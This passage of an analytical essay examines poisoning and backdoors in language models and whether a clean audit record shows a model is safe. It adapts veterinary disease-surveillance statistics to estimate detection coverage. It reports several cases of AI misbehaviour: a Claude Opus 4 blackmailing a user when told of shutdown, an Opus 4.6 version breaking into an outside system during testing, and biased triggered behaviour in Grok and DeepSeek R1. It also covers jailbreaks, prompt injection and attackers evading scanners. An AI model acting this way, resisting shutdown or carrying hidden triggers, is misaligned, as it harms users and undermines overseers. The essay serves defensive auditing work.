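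Willison got the same result on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He could easily see what caused the answer because Grok displayed its reasoning, including a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that Grok showed similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

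This looks a lot like a secret loyalty with a contextual trigger. Willison checked the most obvious alternative explanation, the system prompt, and found that it didn't mention Musk and told Grok to consult a range of sources. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and inferred whose opinion mattered. Grok's responses to small changes in wording support this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a comparison table. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and gave the opposite answer.

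ForkLog took the same behaviour as a sign that somebody had tuned Grok to consider Musk's politics. xAI's account, published on 15 July, was close to Willison's. The company said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI had already called this the wrong policy and promised a fix to the underlying model.

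The innocent explanation is more likely, partly because someone planting a secret loyalty would be unlikely to leave the searches visible. But outsiders can't check it against the training data. They also can't tell which tests Grok 4 had passed, because xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing.

### The jailbreak text in DeepSeek R1

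The best-known claim of real poisoning concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models in public code repositories. In late January, a request that referred to this work got R1 to drop its restrictions, apparently without searching the web. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreak from the repositories during training. It points out that Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

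The evidence that Pliny backdoored R1 is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. They write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model and use the case to show that such attacks are already happening. Figueroa and Pliny produce no training data and no statement from DeepSeek, and the "confirmation" in their post is a tweet by Figueroa. They also report no control, such as a request that named an invented jailbreaker. If R1 had dropped its restrictions just as readily for that request, the repositories would not have been the cause. R1 could also have learned about Pliny's methods from other people's discussions of them.

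A similar trick by Pliny shows how easily people confuse poisoned training data with poisoned search results. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny claimed to have made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics, using text seeded online months earlier. The model had fetched the text with its search tool, so Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classed the trick as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Some observers called it poisoned training data instead, and Simonovich added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model trained on it.

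Even if the R1 claim is correct, it concerns text scraped from the web, not alignment data. It also became public only because the person who wrote the text announced it.

In The Stack's article, Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 cites the older case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released to the public in 2016. Users got it to produce racist abuse by deliberately feeding it poisoned data. But Tay predates today's language models and their alignment training, and its abuse was obvious.

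### Faults that took longer to find

R1 had another fault, which nobody reported for ten months. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test that gave R1 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of an irrelevant detail about the customer, running each task five times per version. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any such detail, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet.

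The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers and appears to be one of the largest increases among the 121 versions, so some of it may be due to chance. But mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

A contextual backdoor would look like this from outside. Ordinary coding tests didn't reveal it, and CrowdStrike found R1's code comparable to that of other leading models in many cases. CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have given it negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. If so, the alignment training produced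 an unintended trigger.

Developers usually try not to reward a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of these chains to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. Users could not see the error, which had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic eventually reported it. The company had also made a smaller error of the same kind in training Opus 4.6.

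Even blatant misbehaviour can go unnoticed in a company's logs for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity evaluation. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, but missed this one because it was in a separate batch. Staff came across that batch in August while compiling material for the independent evaluator METR. Nobody has suggested that poisoned data caused the break-in, but since it took seven months to notice, behaviour as subtle as a rhyming recipe could go undetected for much longer.

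| Fault | Cause | Checks passed | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Several training changes combined, in OpenAI's early assessment | Automated tests and a user trial | About 3 days | Users and OpenAI |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | The model's inference about its owner, according to xAI | Not published | 1 day | Users |
| R1 jailbreak | Scraped repositories, unconfirmed | Unknown | Under a month after release | The author of the text |
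| R1's less secure code | Not established | Ordinary coding tests | 10 months | CrowdStrike |
| Rewarded reasoning in Claude | Technical error | Release checks on two earlier models | Unknown, but spanned three models | Anthropic |

### Which faults become public

A fault in a deployed model becomes public only if someone sees the behaviour, recognises it as a fault and reports it. The flattery and the Musk searches appeared in response to ordinary questions. A dormant backdoor goes unseen because backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions", according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

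Having many users makes some faults more likely to be noticed, but not all. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users asked about marmalade. If the model had the marmalade backdoor, 500 people a week would receive couplets. A few might post screenshots, though most would probably assume the verse was a joke. If the trigger were instead a random string of 27 letters, no user would realistically type it by accident. The fondness for trains would affect far more people than either backdoor, but none of them would see anything wrong with their own answer.

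Known cases overrepresent obvious faults because dormant ones are less likely to be discovered. Suppose deployed models have ten obvious faults, each with a 90% chance of becoming public, and ten dormant ones, each with a 2% chance. On average, the public would hear of nine obvious faults and probably no dormant ones. Someone judging by the news would conclude that model faults are nearly always obvious.

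CrowdStrike's discovery is a partial exception, because no individual user could have noticed that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. The researchers found this by sending the model 30,250 prompts. But they already suspected that politically sensitive subjects might matter, and they describe these biases as fairly easy to anticipate. They could also run the published weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. Probably no one would run that many prompts to test a subject they had no reason to suspect, such as how a model treats ferry companies.

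### From a bad answer back to its cause

Noticing a fault doesn't show that training data caused it. In July 2025, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Fortune (2025) reports. According to Willison, xAI apparently responded by removing a line from that version's system prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims. Grok 4 then gave "MechaHitler" as its surname, but xAI said the model had searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. Users who saw only the answers could not have told whether the cause was the training data, the system prompt or a web search.

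Developers also have an incentive to stop the behaviour before they understand it. xAI added a line to Grok 4's system prompt telling it not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night before it withdrew the update. These were sensible emergency measures, but a new instruction leaves the weights unchanged, and once users stop complaining, developers are under less pressure to find out which data was responsible.

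Some developers do investigate. After Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning in a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause and tried to reproduce the incident in simulation. In the simulations, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that even a model's developers often cannot meaningfully explain its behaviour.

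Even when a developer explains a model's behaviour, the explanation may be too broad to identify an attacker. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a user in a test after learning that it faced shutdown. About a year later, Futurism reports, the company attributed this to the many stories and articles about dangerous AI in the model's training data. That may well be right, but the explanation would also hold if somebody had written a few hundred of those stories to produce exactly this behaviour.

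A developer with good provenance logs might trace the problem to individual records. But those records may not show whether a contractor was careless or malicious, so the company would probably classify the incident as a labelling error, and nobody would add it to a list of attacks.

### Why there might be no confirmed cases

Nobody has confirmed a crude, profitable attack, such as a backdoor that steals passwords, probably mainly because few people have tried. Cost is not much of an obstacle. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. Attackers also have a motive, because coding agents can run commands on their users' machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can trigger remote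 code execution. But to poison another company's alignment data, an attacker needs access to it, which is harder to get than the money.

Attackers also have easier options. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when the attacker gets ten attempts. In June 2026, an attacker reached users of AI tools without touching any training data, by using a contributor's account to plant configuration files in a Microsoft code repository. According to StepSecurity, the files ran code automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into a big developer's training data would be incredibly difficult, but that poisoning the sources a model fetches would be "much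 easier".

These attacks also work immediately, and the attacker can see whether they have succeeded. Poisoned training data might take six months to have an effect, or might never have one. A thief therefore has little reason to poison alignment data. The argument is much weaker for somebody who wants every user's travel advice to favour one company, since a prompt injection affects only the conversations in which the model reads the planted text.

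Some people may have tried to poison alignment data and failed, and nobody would hear about it. Failure is quite plausible for a contractor like Rosa, who can't choose which answers she sees and doesn't know how much honest data will surround her labels. It is a less convincing explanation for an insider who can choose the records and test the result, given how few examples some published attacks needed.

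Other attackers may be waiting until an attack is more useful to them. Banerjee and Aarne think that, at current capability levels, states are unlikely to sabotage AI systems by degrading their abilities, because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expect that to change. A secret loyalty would also become more valuable once AI systems can train their successors and pass the loyalty on. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor now and wait to use it, and the public record would look the same. So even if attackers are waiting, that is reassuring about today's models only if they haven't planted anything yet.

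Companies might also keep quiet about poisoning they have found, though the events of 2026 count against a general habit of secrecy. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, other AI companies disclosed worrying incidents of their own. Anthropic also reported its training errors, which had no outside victim. But Hugging Face could have revealed the hack itself, whereas if a company's staff found 200 dishonest labels before release, nobody outside the company could reveal them. The company could drop the supplier, retrain the model and treat the matter as quality control.

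None of these explanations rules out a successful attack that nobody noticed. The lack of public reports is at least modest evidence against a widely deployed password-stealing backdoor, because thieves would use it and victims would investigate. But the public record would probably look much as it does now whether or not someone had planted a slight bias towards one company, or a trigger they had never used.

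## Calculating what a clean record is worth

A clean result should lower the estimated chance that a model is poisoned by an amount that depends mainly on coverage, the chance that the checks would have caught the poisoning. Veterinarians have long used the same calculation to judge whether a country is free from a disease. The calculation is short, but getting a trustworthy figure for coverage is much harder.

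### The updating rule

Imagine a million models, of which 10,000 (1%) are poisoned. The checks have 50% coverage and never raise a false alarm, so they catch 5,000 of the poisoned models. The other 5,000 pass along with all 990,000 clean ones. That makes 5,000 poisoned models among the 995,000 that passed, or about 0.5%. In general:

P(poisoned, given no alarm) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Here p is the prior (the estimated chance of poisoning before anyone ran the checks) and s is coverage. The table uses a prior of 1%.

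| Coverage | Chance of poisoning after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that the model is poisoned divided by the chance that it isn't. A clean result multiplies the odds by 1 − s, where s is the share of poisonings the checks would catch. Checks that would catch half of all poisonings therefore only halve the odds, and a tenfold reduction requires checks that would catch 90%.

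Real checks raise false alarms, and ignoring them makes a clean result look slightly better than it is. If the checks also flagged 20% of clean models, 50% coverage would lower the 1% to 0.63% instead of 0.50%. Veterinarians usually assume no false alarms because they investigate every positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). Someone auditing a model can't always do that. In the Jane Street contest, for example, one entrant found a convincing trigger that nobody had planted, and only the official answer settled the matter. Wrongly dismissing a real alarm also lowers coverage.

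### Surveys for freedom from disease

Meletis and colleagues describe the veterinarians' task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The earliest methods, from about forty years ago, calculated how many animals to test, assuming that the test was perfect and every animal was equally likely to be infected. Later methods allowed for imperfect tests and for animals that live in herds. The current standard method is the scenario tree, which *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* introduced in 2007 as a way to estimate the sensitivity of each kind of surveillance and combine the estimates into one figure. A study of Danish dairy herds, *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, uses the updating rule in almost the same form.

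The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* defines "confidence" as the chance that surveillance would detect an infection if it were there. A clean survey with 95% confidence therefore doesn't mean a 95% chance that the country is free from the disease. If the chance of infection was 90% before the survey, it is still about 31% afterwards.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, tried the method on wild polio in Nigeria, where it later became known whether the virus had still been present. Health workers looked for the virus in children with sudden paralysis and in wastewater. Both kinds of surveillance miss many infections, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis and the wastewater sites covered about 3% of a district's people in an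 average month. Nightingale and colleagues estimated that the two together had a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus in any one month between 2014 and 2016.

If the chance of detecting the virus is 7% a month, the chance of missing it for 23 months in a row is 0.93²³, or about 19%. With a 50% prior that the virus had gone, 23 months without a detection raise that probability to 84%. The team's fuller model gave 85% for July 2016, after the same number of months. That month, the virus reappeared in Borno state, and genetic analysis suggested that it had been circulating there undetected.

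An estimate of 85% allows for being wrong about one time in seven, so this doesn't discredit the method. An earlier model did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave a more than 99% chance that a case would be detected by the end of that year if the virus was still present, but nobody detected one until July 2016. That model made only a crude allowance for missed cases and so overestimated coverage. By August 2020, after four more years without a detected case, Nightingale and colleagues' estimate had reached 98%.

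Each month without a detection adds evidence that a virus is absent because a spreading virus would give that month's surveillance a new chance to find it. A dormant backdoor doesn't provide new chances in this way, so running the same scanner on the same weights every month would mostly repeat the same miss. Users provide new chances, but only to find faults they can trigger and recognise. Similarly, WOAH lets a country count 25 years without a case as evidence of freedom, with no targeted survey, only if the disease is likely to produce identifiable signs and other conditions are met. Classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and no test detects it in live animals. The European Union therefore replaced the status "free" with "negligible risk" in 2013, according to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*.

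AI developers also treat a clean record as evidence. In its February 2026 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the lack of warning signs in similar earlier models suggests that its training doesn't tend to produce dangerous goals. The company makes an exception for poisoned data, which it says could change a model substantially even if the rest of the training stayed the same. It expects backdoors planted this way to be "especially difficult to catch". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sums up a later Anthropic argument as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". By the updating rule, if a check flags poisoned models more often than clean ones, passing it is evidence that a model is clean, but that evidence may be very weak.

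METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low. Its main disagreement is about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, because a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. METR says it would be less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, but those weeks are almost no evidence against a dormant trigger.

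### Combining several checks

An evaluator has to calculate coverage from the individual checks. All the inputs in the example below are illustrative except the Microsoft scanner's 88% detection rate, which comes from a trial with a single trigger.

Suppose fixed triggers make up 30% of plausible attacks, and the scanner catches 88% of those and nothing else. It then contributes 0.30 × 0.88, or about 26%. Assuming that it catches nothing else is harsh but not absurd, given how rarely leaked text hinted at the contextual backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Suppose also that a data filter catches 5% of all attacks and behavioural tests catch 3%. If the three work independently, an attack escapes only when all of them miss it:

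coverage = 1 − (1 − 0.264) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 32%

Three clean results would then lower a 1% chance of poisoning only to 0.68%.

Assuming that scanners miss attacks independently can greatly overstate their combined coverage. Suppose fixed triggers make up 30% of attacks, and five different scanners each catch 88% of fixed triggers and nothing else. Multiplying their overall miss rates implies a combined coverage of 78%. The true figure can't exceed 30%, because all five scanners miss the other 70% of attacks, and a sixth scanner of this kind would miss them too.

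A safer method is to do the calculation separately for each kind of attack. This table again uses a million models, 10,000 of them poisoned. The sensitivities are invented, but on average they match the figures above.

| Kind of attack | Poisoned models | Filter catches | Tests catch | Scanner catches | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 3,000 | 10% | 0% | 88% | 324 |
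| Contextual trigger | 2,500 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2,352 |
| Diffuse bias | 2,500 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2,250 |
| Secret loyalty | 2,000 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1,900 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 3% | 26% | 6,826 |

The tests get 0% for secret loyalties because the auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found nothing until they knew the politician's name. The filter gets a little more because monitoring the training data worked better in that study.

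Coverage is still about 32%, and the chance of poisoning after three clean results is still 0.68%. These totals barely change because the scanner makes nearly all the detections, so the other checks have little to overlap with. But the number of models with a fixed trigger falls about ninefold, while the number with a secret loyalty falls by only a twentieth. Of the poisoned models that pass, fewer than one in 20 has a fixed trigger.

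The table also shows which improvements would be worth making. A perfect scanner would raise coverage from 32% to 35%, while a new check that caught half of the other three kinds would raise it to 64%.

Checks can share weaknesses even within one kind of attack. A filter and a scanner might both miss a fixed trigger that the attacker planted with very few examples. Nightingale and colleagues treated the two kinds of polio surveillance as independent, but found a weak positive correlation between their sensitivities. They point out that an inaccessible district can hamper both, and conflict had made parts of Borno inaccessible. Shared weaknesses matter more when the checks are stronger. Two checks that each catch 90% of attacks together catch 99% if they are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same ones. With a 1% prior, passing both checks leaves a 0.01% chance of poisoning in the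 first case and 0.10% in the second.

A mediocre check can be useful if its weaknesses differ from those of other checks. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator summaries of conversations that the auditing tool Petri had held with each model. The investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its score on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. An auditor would probably catch more with both methods than with either alone.

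### From one model to a hundred

Suppose somebody checks 100 models and finds no poisoning. If a share q of all models is poisoned and coverage is s, the chance of that result is:

P(no alarm in n models) = (1 − q × s)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

With perfect checks, 100 clean results put the poisoned share at no more than about 3%. With 32% coverage the limit is about 9%, and with 5% coverage it is about 59%. If coverage is below about 3%, 100 clean results would be consistent with every model being poisoned. Lowering the limit to 1% would take clean results from about 935 models at 32% coverage and about 6,000 at 5%.

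Veterinarians use the same formula in reverse. They choose the share of infected animals they want to be able to detect, called the design prevalence, and calculate how many animals to test. A European report on a related form of scrapie, *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, explains that with a design prevalence of 10%, the survey has a better than 95% chance of finding a case if at least 10% of the animals are infected. If it finds none, up to 10% could still be infected.

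Choosing too high a design prevalence can give false reassurance. Nightingale and colleagues used one infection per 100,000 children in a district. When they tried one per 10,000, the calculated probability of freedom from the virus was already high by mid-2015, a year before the virus reappeared. Testing a data filter on heavily poisoned data can likewise give false reassurance about its ability to catch lighter poisoning.

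The formula also treats the models as independent. WOAH warns that infections usually cluster, for example within a herd, and advises survey designers to allow for this. AI models cluster too, because many share a base model, a public dataset or a labelling company. Suppose the 100 models belong to ten families. In the worst case, if one model in a family is poisoned, all of them are, and if the checks miss one, they miss them all. The survey then provides only ten independent results, and the limit at 32% coverage rises from 9% to 81%.

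### How many faults to plant

We can measure a check's sensitivity, the share of a given kind of fault that it catches, by planting faults of that kind. A check with sensitivity s finds n planted faults in a row with probability sⁿ. If the sensitivity is 90%, the chance of finding 29 in a row is just under 5%, so finding 29 out of 29 supports a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Supporting a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 out of 299.

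| Planted faults found | Sensitivity supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 36 of 41 | 76% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The top row shows the result of the blind test by Treutlein and colleagues, in which the auditor found all three saboteurs. The second row shows the Microsoft scanner's result, where 76% is generous because its 41 models weren't fully independent.

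These figures apply only to faults of the same kind, planted in the same way, and they also depend on whether the defender knows the trigger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen 2.5 models of five sizes, from 500 million to 72 billion weights. Training that used the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but safety training without the trigger left it working at four of the five sizes. The experiment measured removal, not detection, but a detection test that used the trigger could be just as misleading about what a defender without it would find.

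Software engineers were planting faults long before anyone trained a language model. Gerald Weinberg described the practice, known as bug seeding or "bebugging", in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, in 1970. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used artificial signals to keep radar operators alert. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, but testers later used the share of seeded bugs they found to estimate how many real ones remained:

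total real bugs ≈ real bugs found × (bugs seeded / seeded bugs found)

If a tester finds 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 20 real ones, the estimate is 25 real bugs in total, so about five remain. This assumes that the seeded bugs are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful if the tester invented them.

The formula doesn't work for poisoned models because it multiplies the number of confirmed real cases, which is zero. It would therefore estimate that no models are poisoned, however poor the checks. The share of planted faults found is still useful, but it belongs in the updating rule as s or in the formula for 100 models.

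Canale proves that an audit that finds only some hidden failures and raises no false alarms can make a model look better aligned than it is, but never worse. If an auditor finds eight failures and knows that the audit catches 80% of them, the true number is probably about ten. An auditor who doesn't know the detection rate can only say that there are at least eight.

Modern software testers also plant faults automatically. In mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to the code and counts how many the tests detect. Doing this with language models would cost more, since each planted fault needs its own training run, but a large developer should be able to afford to fine-tune 299 small models.

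### Guessed inputs and unknown attacks

The prior is a guess. Nightingale and colleagues found that theirs strongly affected how quickly the probability of freedom rose, and they concede that 50% may be optimistic just after a case. But people with different priors can still agree on what a clean result is worth. Coverage of 32% multiplies anyone's odds by 0.68, which lowers a prior of 10% to about 7% and a prior of 0.1% to about 0.07%. An evaluator can report the multiplier and let readers supply their own prior. Readers who chose a prior of 1% partly because no confirmed case exists shouldn't then count that absence again as new evidence.

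The guesses behind coverage are more troublesome. If fixed triggers are 10% of plausible attacks instead of 30%, the scanner contributes 9% instead of 26%, and if they are 60%, it contributes 53%. Testing the scanner can't show which share is right. Wildlife surveys have the same problem. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* used 22 years of records to estimate the probability that an island's koalas were free from an infection. For a design prevalence of 1%, the estimate was 96.5% if the yearly chance of a new introduction was 1%, but 38.9% if that chance was 20%. For a design prevalence of 5%, the estimate stayed above 96% across that range. It is sensible to publish the whole range of estimates, as the koala study did.

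New introductions matter for AI as well, because every training run on new data could introduce poison. If a model has a 0.68% chance of being poisoned and the data for its successor adds a 0.5% chance, the successor starts with about a 1.2% chance, assuming any existing poison carries over. A developer therefore has to keep checking even after a long clean record.

Attackers can also adapt to the checks. Suppose they learn about the scanner and mostly avoid fixed triggers, so that these make up only 5% of attacks. If the other three kinds keep their relative shares, coverage in the example falls from 32% to 11%, and three clean results lower the 1% prior only to 0.89%. An attacker might instead keep the fixed trigger and train the model to evade the check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises this risk for known probes. The scanner could still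 help by pushing attackers towards methods that need more data or better access. That would lower the prior, but the evaluator would have to estimate by how much.

Unknown kinds of attack limit how much a clean record can show, even if the existing checks improve. Nobody can measure a check's sensitivity to an attack nobody has thought of, so a cautious evaluator should count that sensitivity as zero. If unknown kinds make up 20% of plausible attacks, coverage can't exceed 80% even if the checks catch everything else. A clean record can then lower the odds of poisoning at most fivefold, so a 1% prior can't fall below 0.2%.

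*Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a survey of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, handled a similar gap by excluding the areas nobody had sampled and drawing conclusions only about the rest. An evaluator could likewise report that a model probably has no fixed triggers that produce fixed replies, and draw no conclusion about secret loyalties.
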